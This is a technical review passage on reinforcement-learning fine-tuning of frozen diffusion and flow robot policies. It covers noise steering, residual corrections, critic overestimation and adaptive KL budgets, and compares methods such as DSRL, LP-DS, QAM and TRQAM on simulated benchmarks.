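Noise steering needs a deterministic sampler, such as DDIM or the sampler of a flow policy. The frozen policy is then a function $a = f(s, w)$ that turns an observation $s$ and a noise vector $w$ into an action chunk. Diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), introduced by Wagenmaker and colleagues, treats this function as part of the environment. A small network called the noise actor maps the observation to $w$. The frozen policy decodes $w$ into a chunk, the robot executes it, and the resulting reward becomes the reward for choosing $w$. Almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this modified problem. Training doesn't require differentiating through the denoising steps, so it works even if the policy runs on a remote server that returns only actions.

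The simplest version, DSRL-SAC, runs a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic directly on the noise. A more efficient version uses two critics to take advantage of what Wagenmaker and colleagues call noise aliasing, meaning that many noise vectors can lead to the same action. If the demonstrators all did nearly the same thing in some state, most noise vectors decode to nearly the same action chunk, so the result of trying one is informative about the rest.

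The action critic, $Q^A(s,a)$, estimates the future reward of an ordinary action chunk. It learns from recorded experience by making each estimate agree with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next chunk. The noise critic, $Q^W(s,w)$, learns by copying the action critic:

$$\min_{Q^W}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\Big[\big(Q^W(s,w) - Q^A(s, f(s,w))\big)^2\Big]$$

This step needs no robot, because the algorithm only draws random noise, decodes it, and looks up the action critic's estimate. The noise actor then changes its output to increase $Q^W$. On Square, the version with two critics needed about half as many samples as DSRL-SAC. This version can also learn from human demonstrations, which contain actions but no noise. Adding them roughly halved the number of samples needed again on Can and Square.

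In simulation, DSRL came close to the best possible performance on four Robomimic tasks and three locomotion tasks. It needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than the five methods it was compared with, including DPPO. It also raised the success rate of the large robot model π0 from about 20% to about 100% on a pick-and-place task absent from its fine-tuning data, using about 10,000 samples. Results were more mixed in offline training, which used only existing recordings. DSRL was the best or close to the best method on about half of ten simulated tasks. It raised success from 0% to 88% on one task with several objects, but stayed at 0% on two others.

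### Unlikely noise

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that steering is conservative by construction in offline training, when the frozen policy and the critics are trained on the same recordings. They write that a normally trained diffusion policy "will only output in-distribution actions", so the noise actor can choose any noise without making the policy produce unfamiliar actions.

The paper's appendix gives a reason to doubt this. During pretraining, the network rarely sees noise that is unlikely under a Gaussian, so its output for such noise may be unreliable. The method therefore limits each coordinate of $w$ to $[-b, b]$. The paper recommends a $b$ of 1 to 3 for online training and 0.5 to 1.5 for offline training, where it is tuned separately for each task. Keeping the noise familiar to the network thus depends on how $b is set, since the method's construction doesn't guarantee it.

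How familiar depends on the number of dimensions. The Can and Square policies output four actions of seven numbers each, so $w$ has 28 coordinates. The squared length of a 28-dimensional Gaussian vector averages 28, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. At a corner of the box, every coordinate equals $b$ or $-b$, and the squared length is $28b^2$:

| Half-width $b$ | Squared length at a corner | Distance from the Gaussian average |
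|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 2.8 standard deviations below |
| 1.0 | 28 | equal |
| 1.5 | 63 | 4.7 standard deviations above |
| 2.0 | 112 | 11 standard deviations above |
| 3.0 | 252 | 30 standard deviations above |

On Can and Square, DSRL limited each of the 28 noise coordinates to within 1.5 of zero. Only about one Gaussian draw in 6,000 is as far from zero as the corners of the resulting box. But the box also excludes most ordinary noise, because each coordinate falls within the limit 87% of the time, and all 28 do so together in only about 2% of draws. On Transport, the limit was 1, so even the corners were no farther from zero than typical noise.

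Whether a trained actor goes to the corners depends on the noise critic, which trains only on Gaussian draws and so extrapolates there, as the frozen policy does. There is some evidence that actors do move outward. In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) tried limiting each noise coordinate to between −2 and 2 in a related method and found that the actor often got stuck near the boundary.

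Noise can be unusual even when its length is ordinary. For π0 in simulation, a chunk has 50 actions of 32 numbers each, and learning to choose all 1,600 noise values proved difficult, so DSRL chooses 32 values and repeats them for all 50 actions. The result can have an ordinary length, but independent Gaussian noise would almost never repeat like this. About 32 of the 1,600 units of squared length in independent noise lie in the part that all 50 actions share, while all of the squared length of repeated noise lies there. π0 still produced useful movements from the repeated noise. A policy can evidently cope with some kinds of noise that it almost never met in training, but which kinds can only be found by testing.

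Ordinary noise can also produce an action that nobody demonstrated. Suppose half the Push-T demonstrations pass the block on the left and half on the right. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so between noise that gives a left pass and noise that gives a right pass, some noise must give a chunk partway between the two. Random noise rarely lands in this narrow transition, but an actor that chooses its noise can stay there. If the data are symmetric and the network has fitted them well, the vector of all zeros, at the center of every box, decodes to the average of the two passes. The critic will steer the actor away from such noise if it leads to failure, but not if it leads to an odd movement that succeeds.

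Steering also changes how often the robot takes particular actions. An action that the frozen policy produced once in a thousand attempts can become the robot's usual choice. Restricting the noise to a box does not prevent this, because the actor can return the same noise vector every time.

### Fixing the length of the noise

Im and colleagues replace the box with a sphere. Since nearly all high-dimensional Gaussian noise has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, their Latent Policy Steering rescales the actor's output to exactly that length:

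$$w = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{\ell(s)}{\lVert \ell(s) \rVert}$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the raw output of the actor network. The method also trains the base policy on noise from the same sphere, so the actor can't select a length that the policy hasn't practiced on. In a comparison on simulated manipulation tasks, the length grew steadily without this constraint. Both unconstrained noise and noise truncated at 2 gave clearly lower success rates.

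The second change is to drop the noise critic and send the action critic's gradient back through the policy itself. The actor follows the noise critic's gradient, which can be wrong even when the noise critic matches the action critic's values reasonably well. Im and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional example, where the two critics' gradients disagreed most near sharp edges of the data. They make the change practical by using MeanFlow, a type of flow policy that generates a chunk in a single step. Their version of DSRL, trained offline on the same data as their method, did poorly on tasks with two cubes. On a physical arm, it failed all 20 attempts to plug in a light bulb, which was worse than plain behavior cloning.

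Constraining the noise vector to a sphere fixes only its length. The sphere still contains the transition between a left pass and a right pass. The actor also outputs one noise vector per state, so the steered policy has only one response to each observation and loses any variety the pretrained policy had there.

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging*, address the mismatch between critics differently, by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features. An action and any noise that decodes to it then share features, so one value function covers both. They report up to two to three times the performance of other methods. In the general version, however, a second network still has to learn the features of each noise vector by imitating those of the decoded action, so the method copies features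 instead of values. Better value estimates should make steering more efficient but no more conservative.

### Limiting the shift

A box or a sphere restricts where the noise can lie. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, restrict how far steering moves it. Their method, LP-DS, draws ordinary Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and adds a learned shift:

$$w = \varepsilon + \Delta(s, \varepsilon)$$

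If the shift is zero, the robot behaves exactly like the pretrained policy. Because every decision starts from a fresh $\varepsilon$, the steered policy also stays random. The shift network maximizes the noise critic's estimate under a limit on the average squared shift, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \le \delta$. To enforce the limit, LP-DS charges a price $\alpha$ for squared shift and adjusts it during training:

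$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \alpha + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \delta)\big)$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. When the average shift is over the limit, the price rises and pushes the shift back down. When it is under the limit, the price falls, possibly to zero, and the reward has more influence. This is known as a dual update.

The limit can be converted to an approximate KL divergence in nats. Shifting a Gaussian by a constant vector $\Delta$ produces a KL divergence of exactly $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. LP-DS applies the same formula to shifts that vary with $\varepsilon$, which is accurate if they vary slowly. The usual target of 0.35 then corresponds to about 0.18 nats per decision. Decoding noise into actions can't increase the divergence, so the same figure would cap the drift in actions. For a 28-number chunk, the typical shift has length 0.59, while the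 noise has length 5.3.

The approximation breaks down when steering removes one of the ways of doing a task. Suppose a single noise coordinate decides which side of an obstacle the robot passes, with negative values sending it left and positive values sending it right. The smallest change that produces more right passes is to move values slightly below zero to just above it and leave the rest alone. This shift changes abruptly from one noise value to the next, so the formula no longer holds. Such a policy could reduce left passes from 50% to 33% with a target of 0.01, to 16% with a target of 0.1, and to about 3% with a target of 0.35. In the last case, the divergence in actions is at least 0.57 nats, more than three times the nominal figure.

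The limit also applies to the average over states. If steering matters in only one state out of twenty, the whole allowance can be used in that state, which permits a squared shift of 7 there, or a nominal 3.5 nats.

### What the limit preserves

Simsir and Oguz tested variety of behavior on a simple navigation task with four equally rewarding goals in the corners of a square. The pretrained policy visited all four. With a target of 0.01, LP-DS still visited several of them, though less precisely. With a target of 0.05, it took more direct paths and still visited more than one goal. With a target of 0.1, it went to a single goal. DSRL collapsed to one goal immediately, and DPPO settled on only some of the four.

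The results were similar on a longer task with several routes around obstacles. LP-DS kept a broad set of routes at 0.01, kept more than one at 0.05, and concentrated on a narrow route at 0.3. DSRL again kept one route.

These experiments show that the target controls variety, but the settings that preserved variety are far below those in the main benchmarks, where eight of the ten environments used 0.35 or more and the other two used 0.1. Targets aren't directly comparable across tasks, because a task's dimensions and the layout of its noise space determine how much a given shift can change behavior. Even so, the navigation results give no reason to assume that a target of 0.35 preserves several ways of doing a manipulation task. Simsir and Oguz also found that success was similar across a wide range of targets above 0.1. If that holds, the smaller values in that range look like the better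 choice, because they sacrifice little performance and leave less room for drift.

On Adroit Pen, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, the team estimated the entropy of the action distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Both steering methods lowered it, DSRL more than LP-DS. DPPO, which does not limit total drift, kept entropy close to that of the pretrained policy. However, a policy can have as much entropy as the original and still choose different actions.

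Ablations on the same task tested the method's components. Without the adaptive penalty, training was less stable, success was lower and entropy fell steadily. With both the penalty and the hard bound on the noise removed, the policy often used extreme noise and rarely succeeded. Removing only the hard bound did little harm, so the adaptive penalty seems to account for most of the benefit.

LP-DS beat DSRL and the other methods on most tasks in the main simulated comparison, which averaged results over six training runs. On Walker2D, a two-legged locomotion task, LP-DS reached a return of about 5,000, against about 4,000 for the next best method. LP-DS also transferred from simulation to a physical arm on two tasks.

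In one of its plots, DSRL's noise grows to extreme lengths and its performance collapses on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while LP-DS stays stable. But this test allowed both methods noise vectors of length up to 100. DSRL's own setting for HalfCheetah limits each noise component to between -1.5 and 1.5, which caps the length at about 7.3 with six joints and four actions per chunk. The plot therefore shows what happens when steering is almost unbounded, and is weak evidence of how DSRL performs with its recommended settings. The main benchmarks are a fairer comparison because they use DSRL's published settings for Robomimic and locomotion.

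### Changing the frozen network from inside

Choosing the starting noise gives only indirect control over the details of a movement. *Beyond Noise Steering* (Zhang, Sun and Xiu, 2026) adds another way to control the policy. Its actor outputs a noise vector and a second learned vector. A small network converts the second vector into a single adjustment, which the method adds to the frozen policy's internal activations at every denoising step. On six simulated tasks with π0, this made episodes shorter than DSRL did. Turning on a stove, for example, took 66 steps instead of 88.

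Adjusting activations is more precise, but it ties the policy less closely to the demonstrations. The policy was trained with Gaussian noise, so one can at least check whether a given noise vector is typical. There is no comparable check for adjusted activations, which were not part of its training. They can make the policy produce action chunks that no choice of noise would produce, even though its original weights are unchanged.

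### Correcting the action

Residual correction leaves the frozen policy's generation process alone and edits the result:

$$a = f(s, w) + g(s, w)$$

where $g$ is a small trained network. ResiP and Policy Decorator are early methods of this kind for diffusion policies. A designer can bound the correction in two ways. A hard bound squeezes the output of $g$ into a fixed range, such as 5% of the robot's full range of commands. A soft bound subtracts a penalty from the reward objective in proportion to the size of the correction.

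Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, use a soft bound in a method they call distribution-contractive fine-tuning. The correction network minimizes

$$-Q(s, a) + \beta\,\lVert g(s,w) \rVert^2$$

with $\beta$ set to 50 or 100. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a correction can raise the true expected reward by at most 1. At $\beta = 50$, it is therefore worth making only if its squared size is below 0.02, which is a length of 0.14 in normalized action units, spread over the whole chunk. A critic that overestimates rewards would allow more.

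The method switches this penalty off, leaving the size of the correction unlimited, when two conditions hold. The critic must rate the corrected chunk at least as highly as the original, and its estimate must stay slightly below a return the robot obtained in recorded experience. The second condition guards against an overly optimistic critic. Switching the penalty off sped up learning and raised final success on most tasks, with the largest gains on Transport and Tool Hang, a precise task in which the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. A constant penalty would evidently have held back the best corrections on hard tasks.

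During data collection, the robot also samples several noise vectors, corrects each resulting chunk, and executes the corrected chunk with the highest estimated value. This makes the method partly a form of noise selection. In simulation, starting from 50 demonstrations, it raised success on Tool Hang from 45% to over 90% within about 2,000 episodes. ResFit and EXPO, two other residual methods, did about as well on Can and Square but collapsed on the longer tasks. Sun and Song suspect that, without a strong penalty, these two methods' exploration wandered and their errors accumulated.

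Even a small correction can take the robot outside the demonstrated data if it is large relative to the spread of the demonstrations, which varies within a single task. Suppose that people's movements in some direction have a standard deviation of 0.1 in free space but only 0.01 while they insert a peg. If both distributions are Gaussian, shifting the mean by 0.05 produces a KL divergence of 0.125 nats in free space and 12.5 nats during insertion. A fixed bound on the size of the correction applies equally to both cases. Nothing pulls the corrected action back toward the demonstrations, because the frozen policy has already finished denoising when the correction is applied. The resulting errors can compound from one action chunk to the next, as they do in behavior cloning.

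Precise tasks may need such corrections. If the pretrained policy consistently stops a millimeter short of the hole, and no noise vector makes it go further, a residual can fix the problem but steering can't.

Sun and Song describe their method's effect as contraction, meaning that training concentrates the policy on successful actions it already had. Their measurements support the claim of concentration. Action entropy fell most in states where the estimated value rose most, such as just before an insertion. Two attempts that began in nearby positions also stayed closer together than under the pretrained policy. When the team disturbed the robot's actions at random, success fell more slowly than before fine-tuning. These results don't establish that the policy concentrated on demonstrated movements, because attempts could also converge on a path that no person demonstrated.

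Neither steering the noise nor adding a residual to the action performs consistently better. ResiP barely improved π0 in the simulated tasks where DSRL succeeded. When Simsir and Oguz applied their learned shift to the action instead of the noise, performance on Walker2D leveled off much lower. On the Robomimic tasks, though, distribution-contractive fine-tuning learned faster than DSRL and reached higher success. How a method trains and limits its correction seems to matter at least as much as where it applies the correction.

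### How pretraining limits steering

Steering can only select from what the frozen policy can generate. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and that they cannot predict how much a given policy can improve. This was rarely a problem in their tests on Can. DSRL learned more slowly when the base policy was trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations, but it reached about the same success rate, and its solutions were only slightly slower. Training the base policy for three times as many epochs made almost no difference.

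Other experiments found a stronger dependence on the starting policy. Sun and Song got the best results from distribution-contractive fine-tuning when they started with checkpoints from partway through pretraining. Later checkpoints were more consistent but less often produced an action close to the best available. On Transport, demonstrations from operators of mixed skill gave a better starting policy than those from skilled operators alone, but a worse one after fine-tuning. The mixed-skill policy's poor actions were more varied, which Sun and Song think made them harder to correct.

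The limit is clearest on tasks missing from the training data. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, express the requirement as action coverage. A pretrained policy $\pi_0$ covers the demonstrator's behavior $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ if, for some $\kappa > 0$,

$$\pi_0(a \mid s) \ge \kappa\, \pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s)$$

for all actions and observations. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, an action that a demonstrator would take 10% of the time turns up at least once in 1,000 draws on average. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, the robot may never stumble on the action that earns a reward, and reinforcement learning has nothing to amplify. In a simulated task with a cube starting outside the range of the training data, ordinary behavior cloning never succeeded, however many attempts it got, and DSRL stayed near zero after fine-tuning.

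Posterior behavioral cloning tries to add the missing coverage during pretraining. Hong and colleagues describe it as using a set of policies to estimate where the demonstrations leave the right action uncertain, then adding Gaussian noise to the training actions there. The noise is usually unrelated from one moment to the next, so the robot can jitter instead of trying a coherent alternative. In Hong and colleagues' simulated tests, steering a policy pretrained this way worked about as well as steering an ordinary one.

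*TMRL* adds the noise to the policy's inputs instead. During pretraining, the policy receives observations blurred by varying amounts and is told how much. It imitates people as usual when there is no blur. More blur keeps it from distinguishing similar situations, so it produces actions from all of them. With complete blur, it draws from every action in the dataset regardless of the situation. During fine-tuning, the actor chooses both the starting noise and the amount of blur. On the cube task, success rose to nearly 100%. In one attempt, a physical arm had to put a sausage in a pot. The trained actor used strong blur at first, when the pretrained policy would have reached for a carrot, and less once the arm held the sausage.

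With this broader reach, every chunk still resembles something a person once did, but perhaps in front of a different object or with the arm somewhere else. An action that made sense in the demonstration can therefore be out of distribution in the robot's current situation. Hong and colleagues warn that borrowing actions across situations can lead to unsafe behavior, and that the method needs a safety filter or a model that predicts an action's consequences before anyone can rely on it.

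## Learned value functions and adaptive KL budgets

DPPO uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, which is wasteful when every attempt costs robot time. Many of the steering and residual methods avoid this by learning a critic, $Q(s,a)$. It can learn from single recorded steps, in which the robot observed $s$, executed the chunk $a$, received a reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$. Training reduces the temporal-difference error

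$$\big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\,]\big)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $a'$ is a new chunk that the current policy generates for $s'$. The recorded outcome stays valid no matter which policy chose $a$, so old attempts and demonstrations can remain in the training data. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, compared a critic-based method with DPPO on the simulated Square and Transport tasks. DPPO took about ten times as long to reach the same success rates.

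### Why critics cause drift

The current policy may generate a chunk $a'$ that nobody has executed in $s'$, so the critic has to extrapolate its value. Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, but training moves the policy toward high estimates, so the overestimates have more influence.

Suppose ten chunks are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 0.15 too high on average. Temporal-difference training passes this excess back to the previous step, which adds a similar excess of its own. Without discounting or any correction, the estimate 20 decisions earlier would be about 3 too high, on a task whose full reward is 1.

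Actions missing from the data are the most likely to stay overrated, because no recorded outcome has corrected their value estimates. Online training eventually corrects an overestimate, but only after the robot executes the bad action and gets a poor result. Offline training can't make this correction because the robot never tries the action.

A common defense against errors in a learned value function is to train several critics and distrust estimates on which they disagree. In *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, Li and Levine (2026) train ten critics and, on most tasks, use the average of their estimates minus half the standard deviation. This doesn't help when all ten critics make the same mistake.

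### Three ways to use a critic

Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates $N$ chunks and the robot executes the one with the highest estimated value. No chunk can become more than $N$ times as likely as before. If no two estimates are equal, the KL divergence from the original policy is exactly $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.20 nats for 8 samples and 2.50 nats for 32. These limits hold however wrong the critic is. If the policy then trains on the selected chunks and the procedure repeats, the total drift can exceed these limits, because each round starts from the previous round's result. Selection also can't find a good action that the policy never samples.

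Backpropagation also uses the critic's gradient $\nabla_a Q$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the action chunk would raise the estimated value most. The chain rule carries this gradient back through every denoising step to the network's weights, and each step multiplies it by another matrix. If each multiplication enlarged the gradient by half, ten steps would make it about 58 times as large. Patil and colleagues found that backpropagating through the denoising steps often failed catastrophically with flow policies.

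Adjoint matching keeps the critic's gradient but changes how it travels. Li and Levine adapted the technique from research on generative models in a method called QAM. For training, QAM replaces the flow policy's deterministic sampler with a noisy one designed to produce the same distribution of actions:

$$x_{\tau+h} = x_\tau + h\Big(2v(x_\tau,\tau) - \frac{x_\tau}{\tau}\Big) + \sqrt{h}\,\nu(\tau)\,\xi, \qquad \nu(\tau)^2 = \frac{2(1-\tau)}{\tau}$$

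Here $v$ is the velocity field, $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. QAM starts with $g_1 = -\nabla_a Q$ at the finished chunk and works backward:

$$g_{\tau-h} = g_\tau + h\,\nabla_x\Big(2v_0(x_\tau,\tau) - \frac{x_\tau}{\tau}\Big)^{\!\top} g_\tau$$

The field $v_0$ belongs to the pretrained policy. Ordinary backpropagation would use the field in training, so any badly behaved gradients there would compound and make the next update worse. Finally, QAM trains the new field $v_\theta$ by regression toward

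$$v_0(x_\tau,\tau) - \frac{\nu(\tau)^2}{2\lambda}\,g_\tau$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature, written $\beta$ earlier. Each denoising step gets its own target, and if training converges, the policy becomes $\pi_0(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ divided by a constant. That is the KL-regularized optimum with the critic in place of the reward.

In Li and Levine's tests on 50 simulated tasks, QAM scored 44%, a version with the same objective but ordinary backpropagation scored 35%, and a plainer form of backpropagation scored 11%. Backpropagation's reputation for instability is therefore partly due to how people implement it. Li and Levine also warn that adjoint matching can become unstable when the critic's gradients are poor, and they clip gradients to reduce the risk.

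### What a small critic error can do

Dong and colleagues designed Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching (TRQAM) to limit the damage from a faulty critic. They begin with a lemma. Suppose the learned critic $\tilde Q$ differs from the true one $Q$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every action, and reweight the pretrained policy with each. The two resulting policies satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_Q \,\|\, \pi_{\tilde Q}) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi_Q, \pi_{\tilde Q}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{2\varepsilon/\lambda} - 1\big)$$

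Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Both bounds hold because the critic's error changes each weight $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$, and the normalizing constant by at most the same factor. The two policies' probabilities for any action therefore differ by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$.

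Dong and colleagues call this exponential amplification of critic errors, but the lemma doesn't prove that large errors occur. The bound exceeds 1 once $\varepsilon/\lambda$ is above $\tfrac12\ln 3 \approx 0.55$, and it then doesn't limit the error, because total variation can never exceed 1.

The exact worst case is easy to calculate. It occurs when the critic overrates one group of actions by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the rest by $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the group's odds by $e^{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$. The largest possible total variation is then $\tanh(\varepsilon/2\lambda)$, which levels off instead of growing exponentially:

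| $\varepsilon/\lambda$ | Lemma's bound on total variation | Exact worst case | Highest probability for an action that should have 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 3.19 | 0.46 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 201 | 0.91 | 80% |

The last column gives the better reason for caution, because the odds of a rare action can grow exponentially and out-of-distribution actions are rare by definition. The lemma also assumes a single error bound for all actions, but nobody knows such a bound for actions far from the data.

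A high temperature protects the policy from critic errors but also keeps it from improving much when the critic is right. Dong and colleagues conclude that no fixed temperature suits both cases, so TRQAM adjusts $\lambda$ during training.

### Turning the temperature into a budget

TRQAM needs a way to measure how far the policy has moved. In control theory, one can describe fine-tuning as adding a push to the pretrained sampler and paying for its strength. Let the push at time $\tau$ be $\nu(\tau)u/\sqrt{\lambda}$, with a total cost of $\tfrac12\int\lVert u\rVert^2 d\tau$. In a step of length $h$, the push moves the mean of the next sample by $h\nu u/\sqrt\lambda$, while the noise has variance $h\nu^2$ in each coordinate. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here gives $h\lVert u\rVert^2/2\lambda$.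 Adding up the steps gives the path KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{2\lambda}\int_0^1 \lVert u\rVert^2\, d\tau\Big]$$

$P_\theta$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of whole denoising paths under the fine-tuned and pretrained policies. The control cost equals $\lambda$ times the path KL, so minimizing cost minus critic value is the same as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[Q] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Dong and colleagues prove the cost identity in continuous time with Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random processes with the same noise but different drifts.

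The same reasoning gives an estimate that a computer can evaluate. One step of the fine-tuned sampler and one step of the pretrained sampler differ in mean by $2h(v_\theta - v_0)$, so

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_\tau \frac{2h}{\nu(\tau)^2}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau) - v_0(x_\tau,\tau)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Adjoint matching already computes this velocity difference, so the estimate takes almost no extra compute. Velocity changes near the end of denoising add much more to the KL, because little noise remains to mask them. The same change adds 81 times as much at $\tau = 0.9$ as at $\tau = 0.1$. With ten steps, a constant velocity change of length 0.51 uses 0.5 nats of the KL budget. Spread evenly over an action chunk of 25 numbers, that change is about 0.1 per number.

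TRQAM smooths the estimate over recent updates to get $\bar D$ and then adjusts the temperature with the same kind of dual update that LP-DS uses for noise shifts:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar D - \varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}})\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL budget and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the path KL is 1.5 nats and the budget is 0.5, each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.01, which shrinks the velocity changes that the network trains toward.

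A KL budget is easier to interpret than a temperature. On three two-dimensional test distributions, QAM with a temperature of 0.1 moved 3.38, 2.95 and 1.97 nats, while TRQAM with a budget of 1 nat moved 0.97, 1.01 and 1.07. On ten simulated robot tasks with a budget of 0.5, the measured path KL differed from the budget by 5% on average and by less than 13% at 95% of training steps.

The update did not always keep the path KL this close to its budget. In a synthetic test with 16 dimensions and a budget of 0.5, the path KL settled at 1.45 nats and the divergence between final actions was 0.92. Both values exceeded the budget, although the path KL still bounded the action KL, as the theorem states.

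The bound can also be loose, so the policy may move less than the budget suggests. In all 24 settings of that synthetic test, the action KL was at least about 40% of the path KL, but in one of the two-dimensional tests it was only 23%. Strictly, the bound applies to the noisy training sampler, but a flow policy usually acts with its deterministic sampler. The two samplers produce the same distribution only if the trained velocity field is a consistent flow.

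### What happens at a fixed temperature

In simulation, TRQAM's clearest advantage over QAM is stability. On Robomimic's Can task, QAM's training loss rose above $10^{20}$ despite gradient clipping, and its success rate fell from over 80% to near zero. The same happened to QAM-E, a variant that adds a small residual correction to each action. Dong and colleagues tried six temperatures for QAM and eight settings for QAM-E, and training collapsed with most of them on both Can and Lift. On Square, the loss grew more slowly. TRQAM stayed stable on all three tasks with KL budgets from 0.01 to 1.5 nats.

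This supports adaptive control but doesn't directly confirm the lemma. The lemma describes a policy that has fully converged on a slightly wrong critic, whereas a loss of $10^{20}$ means training is diverging. Adjoint matching follows the critic's slope, which can be very steep even when the critic's estimate is nearly right.

Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by cutting the number of critics from ten to two, which should make the estimates worse. Average success on ten tasks fell from 37% to 30% for QAM and from 73% to 69% for TRQAM. QAM's drop was larger, as predicted, but the difference was small and QAM's results varied greatly between runs.

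The main comparison used OGBench, a simulated benchmark in which robots navigate mazes, move cubes and solve puzzles. After offline training on 50 tasks, with eight runs each, TRQAM averaged 68% success, compared with 46% for DSRL (the best baseline), 45% for QAM-E and 35% for QAM. TRQAM stayed ahead during later online training, also in simulation.

The size of TRQAM's lead is less certain than the ranking. Li and Levine earlier reported 44% for QAM, 46% for QAM-E and 38% for DSRL on the same ten groups of tasks. The two studies used different datasets in three of the groups and pretrained their policies differently. On the smaller puzzle, QAM scored 100% in the earlier study and 15% in the later one. TRQAM's 68% is well above the baselines in both studies.

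OGBench's recordings show free exploration and play rather than demonstrations of the test tasks. With this data, a KL budget keeps the policy close to a wide range of movements, which constrains it less than keeping it close to demonstrations of one task.

### Inside the sampler or in the loss

Dong and colleagues also tested whether it matters where $\lambda$ acts. An external version leaves QAM's targets unchanged and adds $\lambda \hat D$ to the training loss, adjusting $\lambda$ by the same rule. Both adaptive versions beat plain QAM on two OGBench tasks. On the three Robomimic tasks, TRQAM stayed close to each budget, but the external version drifted well over its budget at all six settings and its success rate dropped.

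Their explanation is that an external penalty competes with the critic's signal during training, while an internal $\lambda$ changes the target itself. The published formulas suggest that scale also matters. If training minimized each loss exactly, an internal $\lambda$ of 20 would divide the velocity change by 20, while an external $\lambda$ of 20 would only halve it with ten denoising steps. A larger external weight or a faster adjustment might have tracked the budget better, so the experiment doesn't show that external penalties must fail.

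### How large a budget

Dong and colleagues tried budgets from 0.5 to 4 nats on one task from each of the ten OGBench groups. Tight budgets worked best in five groups, including all three cube groups and two humanoid mazes. On Puzzle-4x4, in which an arm presses buttons to change a grid of lights, success instead kept rising as the budget grew. With 0.5 nats everywhere, the overall average fell only from 68% to 63%, but success on Puzzle-4x4 fell from 99% to 62%.

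They attribute the exception to the puzzle's large number of possible states. That can't be the whole explanation, because they chose a budget of 0.5 for offline training on the giant ant maze, which they describe as having the largest state space in the benchmark. They raised the budget to 3 for online training, which let the robot explore more and reach about 98% success on one maze task.

A better explanation may be that the puzzle needs actions that are rare in the data. Making a policy always take an action that it previously took with probability $p$ requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats. A budget of 0.5 is enough for an action that it took 61% of the time, and a budget of 4 is enough for one that it took 1.8% of the time. Li and Levine warn that KL limits hold a policy back when good actions are very rare in the data. In their study, QAM scored 0% on Puzzle-4x4, while QAM-E,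 whose corrections can reach actions outside the data, scored 39%. Like the KL budget, the limit on correction size had to be loosened for this task. In the settings that Dong and colleagues adopted from Li and Levine, corrections could be as large as 0.9 on the puzzle but no more than 0.1 on any other task.

Even a tight budget allows drift. Like LP-DS's limit, it constrains only the average divergence over states, and the divergence adds up over an episode. An episode of the two-cube task can last 100 decisions, so a budget of 0.5 nats per decision allows about 50 nats in total. Dong and colleagues warn that a KL bound doesn't rule out unsafe behavior on a deployed robot.

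### Correcting the critic as well

A KL budget limits how far a faulty critic can move the policy, but it doesn't make the critic more accurate. Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) work on both problems in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*. Their method, SQAM, drops the matrices from the backward pass because they are nearly diagonal on average, and uses $-\tau\nabla_a Q$ at every step instead. It keeps TRQAM's KL budget by default.

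This shortcut did poorly on the hardest cube tasks until the team changed the critic's training. They added the term

$$c\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi) - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\big)$$

to the critic's loss, where $a_\pi$ is the policy's own action and $a_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded one. Minimizing it lowers the estimate for the action the policy wants to take relative to the one with a known outcome. Two alternatives helped little. One trained the critic only on recorded actions, and the other penalized the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Neither directly corrects an inflated estimate at $a_\pi$.

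SQAM reached 75% on the same 50 tasks, though it was worse than TRQAM in some groups:

| Method | All 50 tasks | Puzzle-4x4 | Two cubes | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAM | 35% | 1% | 71% | 18% |
| DSRL | 46% | 61% | 72% | 9% |
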